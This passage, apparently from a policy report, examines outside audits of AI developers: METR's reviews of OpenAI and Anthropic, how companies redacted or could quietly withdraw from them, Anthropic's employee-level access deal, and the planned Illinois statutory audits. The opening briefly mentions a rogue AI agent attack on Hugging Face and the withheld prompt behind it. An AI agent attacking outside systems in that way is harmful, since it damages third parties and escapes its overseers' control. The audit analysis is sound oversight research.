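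OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt it gave the agents. The joint report describes the substance of the prompt, but neither report gives its exact wording.

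### What reviewers may tell the public

METR's statement about redactions resembles an audit opinion, but it covers only what the company removed before publication. The joint report's discussion of its limitations addresses whether the reviewers saw enough.

METR used the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. METR also borrowed the word "qualified" for a statement that warns readers of important removals. The report carries no such warning because METR judged that the supporting details the companies removed, though interesting, weren't important enough to its conclusions.

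The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could withdraw without a public announcement until it had approved the use of its private information. METR admits it offered this option partly to protect its relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it rarely contested redactions and left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

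Disclosure rules give financial auditors an advantage. When the auditor of an American listed company resigns, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose any serious disagreement about the audit's scope. If an AI company had withdrawn from METR's study, the public would not have heard of it.

Anthropic has since agreed to better terms. In October 2026 it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may share anything with the researchers except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Commercial strategy isn't one of these exceptions, though the risk-assessment staff may not see every launch plan themselves. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require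 redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Wide access doesn't guarantee an informative public report. In November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, under a separate, earlier arrangement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, but that Anthropic's redactions limited how it could present its more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

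### From voluntary reviews to the Illinois audits

These developers' experience shows that a company can share commercially sensitive material with outsiders and still publish a redacted report. But they all chose to let reviewers in, so we can't tell from their experience what an unwilling company would do. When the developer set the questions, reviewers usually learned much more about its models than about its management.

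The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so nobody yet knows how companies will interpret "reasonably necessary" or how the attorney general will respond to a refusal. It should help that a developer can't quietly withdraw from a legally required audit, but it might have its lawyers examine each request and supply only what the law requires. OpenAI invited METR back twice without a legal duty to do so, and may have done it because it wanted people to believe the findings.

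A developer can also influence a statutory audit by choosing which document contains its commitments. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate compliance frameworks to meet laws such as California's SB 53. If it does the same in Illinois, the auditor will probably check it against the compliance framework. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's existing compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Illinois requires a framework to cover risks from internal use, so Anthropic couldn't omit them there. But the auditor might have no duty to check promises that appear only in the voluntary policy, including the one about outside review.
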